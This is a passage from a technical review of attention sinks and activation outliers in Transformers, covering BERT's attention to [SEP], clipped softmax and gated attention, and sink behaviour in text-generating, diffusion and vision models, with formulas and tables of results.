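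The frequency and no-op explanations are compatible. A head can only put unused attention on tokens that are reliably present, so the need for a no-op could explain why outliers arise at all, while frequency could determine which tokens acquire them. On this view, heads would still need outliers if [SEP] were rarer.

### Clipped softmax

If outliers arise because softmax makes it hard to do nothing, a model with an easier way to do nothing should not develop them. Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction by training models from scratch with two alternative forms of attention. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

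$$\alpha' = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\alpha + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\; \gamma \le 0$$

The new weight is exactly zero whenever

$$\alpha \le \frac{-\gamma}{\zeta - \gamma}$$

(The paper's formula for this threshold omits the minus sign, which would make the threshold negative.) With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, the threshold is $0.03/1.03 \approx 0.029$. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of 0.008, so every weight is clipped to zero and the head outputs zero without needing a [SEP] or a gap between scores. A relevant word with a softmax weight of 0.95 keeps almost all of it, since $1.03 \times 0.95 - 0.03 \approx 0.95$. Clipped weights also pass back no gradient, so training no longer constantly pushes the scores further apart.

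A drawback of these settings is that attention spread evenly over 35 or more tokens always produces an output of zero. A head can therefore no longer average over a whole paragraph, as some heads in BERT's lower layers appear to do.

The effect also depends on input length. When attention is spread evenly over 25 tokens, each gets a weight of 0.04, and about 28% of the total remains after clipping. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore suggest setting $\gamma = -a/n$ for inputs of $n$ tokens. In a six-layer BERT, values of $a$ between 2 and 4 worked well for lengths from 32 to 256. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, found that models trained with the original method did worse at full precision when transferred to other tasks or tested on texts of other lengths. They proposed a version whose normalization does not depend on length.

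### Gated attention

The second alternative leaves softmax alone and gives each head a switch. For token $i$, the head's output becomes

$$y_i = \sigma\big(G(x_i)\big) \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The gate $\sigma(G(x_i))$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the token being updated. In the simplest version, $G$ is a weighted sum of 64 components of the token's vector plus an offset. The gate cuts a head's output to 1% when $G$ is about −4.6, regardless of the input's length or where the head attends.

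Like softmax, a sigmoid gate never reaches exactly zero. If gating still prevents outliers, then the model only needs an easy way to get close to zero, and exact zeros aren't essential.

### Retraining BERT

Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base on books and Wikipedia for a million steps, using only masked-word prediction and sequences of 128 tokens. They trained each version twice and then quantized it to 8 bits. The second column of the table gives the attention that remains if a head spreads it evenly over 128 tokens. The largest activation is averaged over the validation data.

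| Attention | Left when spread evenly | Perplexity | Largest activation | 8-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 1 | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| Clipped, γ = −0.003 | 0.62 | 4.46 | 688 | 636 |
| Clipped, γ = −0.005 | 0.37 | 4.44 | 407 | 75 |
| Clipped, γ = −0.01 | 0 | 4.35 | 198 | 7.06 |
| Clipped, γ = −0.015 | 0 | 4.37 | 38.9 | 4.54 |
| Clipped, γ = −0.025 | 0 | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
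| Clipped, γ = −0.03 | 0 | 4.41 | 20.4 | 4.55 |
| Gated, small network | – | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| Gated, weighted sum | – | 4.48 | 177 | 5.13 |

The best clipped model had outliers about 34 times smaller than the ordinary model's and lost little to quantization. Gating was less consistent. Its outlier figure of 39.2 comes from a gate with a small hidden layer and has a standard deviation of 26. The simpler gate left much larger outliers.

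The results with clipped softmax follow the theory quite closely. Attention spread evenly across all tokens becomes a complete no-op once $\gamma$ falls below about −0.008, and the largest activation drops from 407 to 38.9 as $\gamma$ goes from −0.005 to −0.015. The drop continues past −0.01, probably because real scores are never perfectly equal, so $\gamma$ has to be somewhat below the threshold to produce a no-op.

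Clipping only at the upper end serves as a control. With $\gamma = 0$ and $\zeta = 1.03$, a head can give [SEP] a weight of exactly 1, but the weights of other tokens never reach zero. The largest activation stayed at 741. So among the clipped models, the reduction in outliers came from letting heads ignore tokens completely, and altering the softmax was not enough by itself.

The outliers seem to be much larger than they need to be, even in the ordinary model. When Bondarenko and colleagues reduced the model's parameters to 6 bits using a different rule for setting the range, they also happened to clip the activations, which lowered the largest from 577 to 158. Perplexity with 8-bit activations then improved from 1,294 to 6.49. This agrees with the calculation for layer normalization, which gives almost the same output for values of 158 and 577.

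### Where clipping failed

Clipped softmax did not help OPT, a family of text-generating models. In the main comparison for the 125-million-parameter version, the clipped and gated models also differed from the ordinary one in a second way. Bondarenko and colleagues applied weight decay, a constant pull towards zero, to their layer normalization scale parameters, which are exempt by default. The detailed results separate the two changes.

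| Attention | Weight decay on scale | Perplexity | Largest activation | 8-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| Ordinary | yes | 15.96 | 87.7 | 39.46 |
| Clipped | yes | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.22 |
| Gated | no | 15.50 | 35.8 | 16.25 |
| Gated | yes | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |

Weight decay alone cut the largest activation to about a quarter of its size, and clipping reduced it little further. Gating cut it roughly tenfold with or without weight decay, so the evidence for its effect on OPT is strong. The largest activation is an incomplete measure of how well a model will quantize, since weight decay gave the ordinary model smaller outliers but quantization hurt it more.

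Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for why clipping failed, but input length is a plausible cause. A token in OPT can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the tenth token spreads its attention over ten tokens and the 500th over 500. At the setting in the table, $\gamma = -12/512$, evenly spread attention is clipped to zero only from the 44th token onwards. Liao and Monz's length-invariant version works on models of this kind, which suggests that length was at least part of the problem.

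The results for a vision transformer, which classifies images from small patches, need a similar correction. In the main comparison, accuracy after 8-bit quantization rose from 69.24% to 79.77% with clipping and 79.82% with gating, but both of those models also had an extra layer normalization near the input. Adding only this normalization to the ordinary model raised accuracy to 79.62%. Without it, accuracy was still 78.71% with clipping and 79.16% with gating, so the normalization, clipping and gating each produced most of the gain when used alone.

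### What retraining establishes about the cause

The BERT experiments are good evidence that ordinary training produces outliers at least partly because attention heads have no easy way to do nothing. Two different modifications reduced the outliers, changing the strength of the clipping had the effect the theory predicts, and the retrained models predicted masked words slightly better than the original. If the outliers had some other essential function, removing them would probably hurt performance. The later results on transfer leave some doubt about whether removing them is harmless.

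The experiments do not show that softmax is the only cause. Changing layer normalization or its parameters greatly reduced outliers in OPT and the vision transformer without changing softmax. Puccetti and colleagues also found no outlier dimensions in a protein-sequence Transformer or a speech Transformer. They attribute this to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. Softmax therefore produces outliers only under some further condition, perhaps the presence of a few very common tokens with little content.

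The link to delimiter attention is also less well tested than the link to outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues compared example attention maps from the retrained models. Under clipping, small weights were more spread out and large ones closer to 1, while in the gated model the gate suppressed some of the updates. They did not report what share of attention [SEP] receives in each model. If the no-op hypothesis is right, this share should fall sharply, particularly in the middle layers, where it exceeds half in ordinary BERT. If it stayed high, the outliers would have been a means of attending to [SEP], but the attention would need another explanation.

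The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* cites the 2023 experiments for its no-op account of BERT but adds no independent measurement on an encoder. A simple way to get one would be to repeat Clark and colleagues' layer-by-layer count on a BERT with clipped softmax or gated attention.

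## From BERT's delimiters to attention sinks in later models

In text-generating models, the counterpart to BERT's [SEP] is the first token of the input. Most heads give it a large share of their attention, whatever the token is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) called such tokens "attention sinks", and later work kept the term. Explanations of sinks since then come mostly from text-generating models, so whether they apply to BERT needs checking.

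### How the attention sink got its name

Xiao and colleagues wanted chatbots to handle conversations of unlimited length. A text-generating model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store grows with the text. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits its size, but this method fails as soon as the first tokens are dropped. The table gives perplexity on long books, with the same total number of stored tokens across each row.

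| Model | Only recent tokens | First token kept too | First four kept too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping the first four tokens, but of the models here, only Llama-2-7B needs more than one. They suggest that models use several sinks when their training texts have no consistent first token. Llama-2's training code adds a start marker before it cuts the text into pieces, so most pieces begin with an arbitrary token. Removing the first tokens made Falcon and Pythia noticeably worse and Llama-2 unusable.

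The first tokens matter because they absorb attention, and their content has little effect. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 without them, 5.40 with the original four, and 5.60 with four line breaks in their place. In most layers of Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token often gives more than half of its attention to the first token, whereas an even split would give it 0.02%. Deleting the first token removes most of the softmax denominator and inflates all the other weights, as masking [SEP] does in BERT.

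Xiao and colleagues discuss BERT only in their appendices, where they show attention maps of BERT-base (uncased) for one sentence. In most layers, [SEP] receives disproportionate attention. They propose that sinks occur in all Transformers. They do not cite the BERT attention studies of 2019, but they credit Bondarenko and colleagues with a similar observation about outliers.

### What the 2019 studies had anticipated

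Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trace the phenomenon further back in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* They note that *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* called it "null attention" in 2019, and that Clark and colleagues described a similar no-op in BERT.

Clark and colleagues' 2019 work anticipated both the pattern and the no-op explanation. Xiao and colleagues think the first token becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it, which resembles Clark and colleagues' point that delimiters are reliably present.

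Nobody in 2019 predicted how badly a model could fail without its sink. Removing a sink changes every attention weight at once, so the small gradients for [SEP] don't show that removal would be harmless. The early studies also measured attention in trained models, so they couldn't show which features of the architecture or training produce sinks. Later work linked sinks to short value vectors and activation outliers.

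### Defining and counting sinks

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* defines a sink as a token that receives heavy attention but contributes little information relative to that attention. It lists [SEP] and [CLS] as examples. Elsewhere it calls them "global semantic aggregators", which contradicts its definition, because a useful summary would justify the attention they receive.

The numerical criteria don't transfer well to BERT either. Barbero and colleagues use a measure from Gu and colleagues (2024), which counts the heads whose average attention weight on the first token exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3. If this measure were applied to each [SEP] separately, it would not count a BERT head that split half of its attention evenly between two [SEP] tokens, because each would get only 0.25.

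The survey also describes a criterion that counts a token as a sink if its column sum in the attention map is far above the average, for example 1,000 times as large. Because each row sums to 1, the average column sum is 1, and no column sum can exceed the number of tokens. BERT's inputs have at most 512 tokens, so no token in BERT could meet a threshold of 1,000 times the average.

### Which token becomes the sink

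Tokens in a text-generating model can't attend to later ones, so the first token is the only one that all the others can attend to, which makes it the natural sink. The first token can attend only to itself, so if it is always the same start marker, its vector is the same for every text and can't contain a summary of what follows. The architecture therefore rules out the aggregation explanation for a fixed first token, whereas ruling it out for BERT takes evidence about what [SEP] attends to.

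BERT has no such restriction, so any token that is reliably present can serve as a sink, whatever its position. This fits the shift in attention from [CLS] to [SEP] to punctuation across BERT's layers, which would be hard to explain if only the first token could be a sink.

In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) used a method from Gu and colleagues to test how much a token's position affects whether it becomes a sink in a text-generating model. They inserted the same token at a chosen position in every training text. In second position, it drew attention away from the first token. When they placed it more than about 16 tokens from the start, the first token became the sink again. Thus, a token that is always present makes a good sink in these models only if nearly all other tokens can attend to it.

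By contrast, *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that the sink moves from one token to another between generation steps in two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. These models attend in both directions, as BERT does, and generate text by filling in a row of [MASK] tokens over several steps. The sink often falls on a [MASK] token, which stops being available once the model fills it in. The sinks have shorter value vectors than other tokens, with an average length of 2.36 against 7.60 in LLaDA and 3.15 against 7.79 in Dream.

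These models are more like BERT than Llama is, since they predict masked tokens from context on both sides. Their sinks support the view that a bidirectional model uses any available low-content token as a sink. BERT's sinks may be stable simply because its inputs always contain [CLS] and [SEP].

### Surplus attention and implicit biases

Xiao and colleagues' explanation is essentially the no-op hypothesis. They argue that the sink absorbs the surplus attention that softmax forces a head to give. This explanation applies unchanged to BERT, because BERT uses the same softmax.

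*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that sinks supply a constant that the model needs. The paper examines a few extremely large values in the vectors passed between layers. In LLaMA2-7B, one short input produced about 40,000 values per layer, of which at most four were "massive". The largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. The massive values occur in two fixed components of the vectors for the first token and the first period or line break, and attention concentrates on the same tokens.

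To see what this attention contributes, Sun and colleagues split a head's output into the part from the sink tokens $S$ and the part from all others:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) + \sum_{j \notin S} \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

In LLaMA2-7B, the first sum was nearly the same for every token and similar across inputs. It therefore works like a bias, a fixed vector $c$ that the head adds regardless of the text. If $c$ is close to zero, the head performs a no-op; otherwise, it changes each token's representation without adding information about the text.

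They then altered the massive activations where they first appear. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| Set to zero | infinite | 5,729 |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 4.88 |

Replacing the massive activations with their averages did no harm, so the models don't use them to carry information about a particular text. The failure when they are set to zero is harder to interpret, because the tokens also lose the attention they attracted. The model could fail because it lost the constant $c$ or because its idle heads began attending to words.

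Much of this resembles BERT, whose outliers also occur in a few fixed components at [SEP], periods and commas. Sun and colleagues suggest that delimiters are good places to store biases because they carry little meaning that could be lost. But the experiments on BERT's outlier dimensions set them to zero, which can't show whether they hold a constant or a signal that varies with the text. Setting them to their averages would be a simple test of the bias explanation in BERT.

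The best evidence from a bidirectional model comes from vision transformers with "registers", which are extra learned tokens. Darcet and colleagues had introduced registers and thought such tokens gather global information about the image. Sun and colleagues replaced the registers' vectors in every layer with averages over 10,000 images, which removed any information about the current image. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four sizes of the model. It fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. The registers, like [SEP], could have collected a summary of the input, but classification didn't depend on one, although other tasks might.

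The bias explanation broadens the no-op hypothesis more than it competes with it. The short transformed vectors of [SEP] suggest that $c$ is often small in BERT, though it may still matter.

### Protection against too much mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads help a model by slowing the mixing of information between tokens. Each attention layer adds to this mixing, which can eventually make the tokens' vectors too similar for the model to distinguish. If a head instead gives 90% of its attention to a sink token that doesn't change, a change in any other token affects the head's output only a tenth as much as it otherwise would.

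They make this precise with a bound on how strongly token $j$'s final vector can respond to a change in the input vector of token $i$:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ is a constant that limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the sum of all heads' attention weights for one step of the path, plus a term for the residual connection. The bound grows with the number of paths, so Barbero and colleagues expect stronger sinks in deeper models and in models trained on longer texts.

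BERT doesn't get this protection automatically. In a text-generating model, later tokens can't change the first token, so their changes can't spread through the sink. In BERT, [SEP] can pick up a change from a word and pass it on. Suppose ordinary tokens give 90% of their attention to [SEP] and 10% to words, and [SEP] also gives 10% of its attention to words. Over two attention steps, the paths from words through [SEP] have a total weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while those through another word have 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. By attention weight alone, [SEP] would be the main route for mixing. It protects against mixing only if its transformed vector is short enough to weaken the second step.

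The evidence for the theory comes from text-generating models and is mixed. In Gemma 7B, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", altered the other tokens' vectors more when Barbero and colleagues removed the start marker. But removing the marker can break a model for other reasons. In their own small models trained with a fixed start marker, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The larger changes in Gemma may therefore result from the model malfunctioning.

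Consistent with the theory, the share of heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average rose with model size, from 46% in Llama 3.1 8B to 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. The no-op hypothesis could also explain this trend. The largest version has 16,128 heads, and if many of them have narrow functions, most of those functions will not apply at any given token.

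A more specific prediction concerns the length of the training texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, using the setup from Gu and colleagues' study of when sinks emerge. No model had sinks at the start. Sinks developed during training, faster and in more heads when the training texts were longer. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens developed almost none.

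BERT doesn't fit this pattern well, since most of its training used inputs of exactly that length. The BERT that Bondarenko and colleagues retrained never received a longer input, yet it developed activations of over 700. Some of the mismatch may come from the measurement, which counts only attention to the first token and would miss a sink elsewhere. Barbero and colleagues also suspect that longer training would have strengthened the sinks. In addition, BERT's inputs always contain the same special tokens, while a text-generating model's first token is often an arbitrary word. In models trained on 2,048-token texts, a fixed start marker raised the share of heads with a sink from 65% to 91%. Still, BERT doesn't seem to need long texts to develop sinks, so protection against mixing is at most part of the explanation.

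The no-op and mixing explanations can both be right, because the first concerns what a single head does and the second concerns why the whole model benefits. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. In their example, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. This is the same arrangement Clark and colleagues proposed for head 8-10 in BERT, and here the vector lengths support it.

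### Sinks that carry information

A sink that absorbs surplus attention can also carry information. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tried to make use of the first token, the start marker, in language models and in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They changed one layer so that the start marker could attend to the whole prompt while the model processed it. Later tokens could then get information about the prompt from the marker.

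Normally the marker's vector was nearly the same for every input. After the change, the right input out of 500 could be identified from the vector up to 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by guessing. Average accuracy was 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points above the best alternative method in four vision-language models, and 1.4 and 3.6 points above it in two text-only tests. Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the data, so the gains may be smaller without this tuning.

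The marker also became a weaker sink in all five settings measured, with attention to it falling by between 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Heavy attention in these models therefore seems to depend partly on the token being uninformative. The experiment shows that a model can read information added to its sink, but it leaves open whether sinks normally carry any. The nearly constant vectors in the unmodified models suggest that this one does not.

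RoBERTa, an encoder closer to BERT, gives a similar result. In *CTR-Sink*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) used it to predict whether a user will click on an item, from a text listing the user's earlier actions. They inserted extra tokens between the actions as sinks. On a dataset of video recommendations, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.8133 to 0.8141 with copies of [CLS], and to 0.8175 with tokens that encoded how far back each action was. RoBERTa attended heavily to these informative tokens, but Qwen, a text-generating model, still attended mostly to its first token.

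Li and colleagues trained RoBERTa to use these tokens, so the result is weak evidence of what [SEP] does in ordinary BERT. But it shows that separators in a bidirectional encoder can receive heavy attention and also carry useful content.

### Does a sink disappear when the model has an alternative?

If heads use sinks because softmax gives them no better option, providing one should change where the attention goes. Researchers have tried several designs:

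| Alternative | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sink token at the start | 160-million-parameter text generator | the sink moved to the new token |
| Registers | DINOv2 vision transformer | massive activations moved to one register |
| Learned key and value in each head | GPT-2 | massive activations disappeared |
| Learned bias in the softmax denominator | GPT-OSS | a sink remained |
| Weights that can fall to zero | Fu and colleagues' text generators | the sink weakened |
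| Dedicated sink token | diffusion language models | the moving sink became stable |

The learned sink token of Xiao and colleagues replaced the first tokens as the sink, but it made the model more dependent on having one. With only this token and the 1,023 most recent ones, their model had a perplexity of 18.01, while the ordinary model needed its first two tokens to reach 18.05. Without the sink token, perplexity rose to 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model without its first tokens.

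They also tried adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are zero. That model had a perplexity of 19.90 with one initial token and needed four to reach 18.01, so it still relied partly on ordinary tokens. A head can attend to the zero token, but it needs a very wide score gap to put nearly all its attention there. The zero token always scores 0, so for it to receive 99% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, each of those must score about −11.5.

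Sun and colleagues gave every head of GPT-2 a learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ that belong to no token. Training can adjust $k'$ directly, so the model doesn't need an extreme activation at a real token to create a high attention score. The massive activations disappeared and performance stayed the same. They remained in a GPT-2 that had only an added sink token. This agrees with the results of clipped softmax and gating in BERT, although Sun and colleagues tested only a small GPT-2.

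GPT-OSS, a family of models from OpenAI, uses a related design with a learned number $b$ in each head's softmax denominator:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}$$

The biases in GPT-OSS's attention softmax let the weights on tokens sum to less than 1. Fu and colleagues call these biases virtual sink tokens, yet their attention maps of GPT-OSS still show a sink, even for a text that repeats one word. They don't report how much attention the biases absorb, so the maps don't show how much stronger the sink would be without them.

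Their own method subtracts a small amount from each softmax weight and sets negative results to zero:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \alpha_{ij} + \frac{\tau}{i}\right)$$

Each head learns its own $\tau$, which starts at −1, and $i$ is the number of tokens that token $i$ can see. Attention spread evenly over those tokens therefore becomes exactly zero at every position, which clipped softmax with a fixed threshold did not achieve in OPT. Fu and colleagues report a weaker sink and that 59.58% of weights are zero on average. They also changed the position encoding, so the new softmax may not be the only cause of the models' overall performance.

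According to Zhang and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues' (2025) version of gated attention can suppress sinks in text-generating models. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a dedicated sink token in diffusion language models. The sink token could attend only to itself, while all other tokens could attend to it. The table shows each method's average score on eight benchmarks, in percent.

| Diffusion model | Ordinary | Gated attention | Sink token |
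|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, from a text generator | 40.6 | 42.9 | 45.8 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, from a text generator | 53.9 | 47.2 | 55.4 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 34.4 | 37.7 | 39.9 |

The sink token had the best average score in all three cases, although it lowered some individual scores. Gating helped the small models and harmed the larger one. Zhang and colleagues think adding gates to a model that has already learned to work without them can make training unstable. That would also explain why gating did better in the model trained from scratch.

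The sink token attracted a significant part of the attention, and it worked about as well at the end of the text as at the beginning. For the smaller converted model, accuracy on a set of easy science questions was 55.5% with the token at the front and 56.1% at the end. Position should make little difference when every token can attend to the whole input, as in BERT. Because the sink token receives no information from the text, it cannot pass on a summary of it. A bidirectional model can therefore benefit from heavy attention to a token that contains no information about the input, as in the no-op hypothesis for [SEP]. The experiment doesn't show whether the token adds almost nothing or a useful constant, since its value vector need not be zero.
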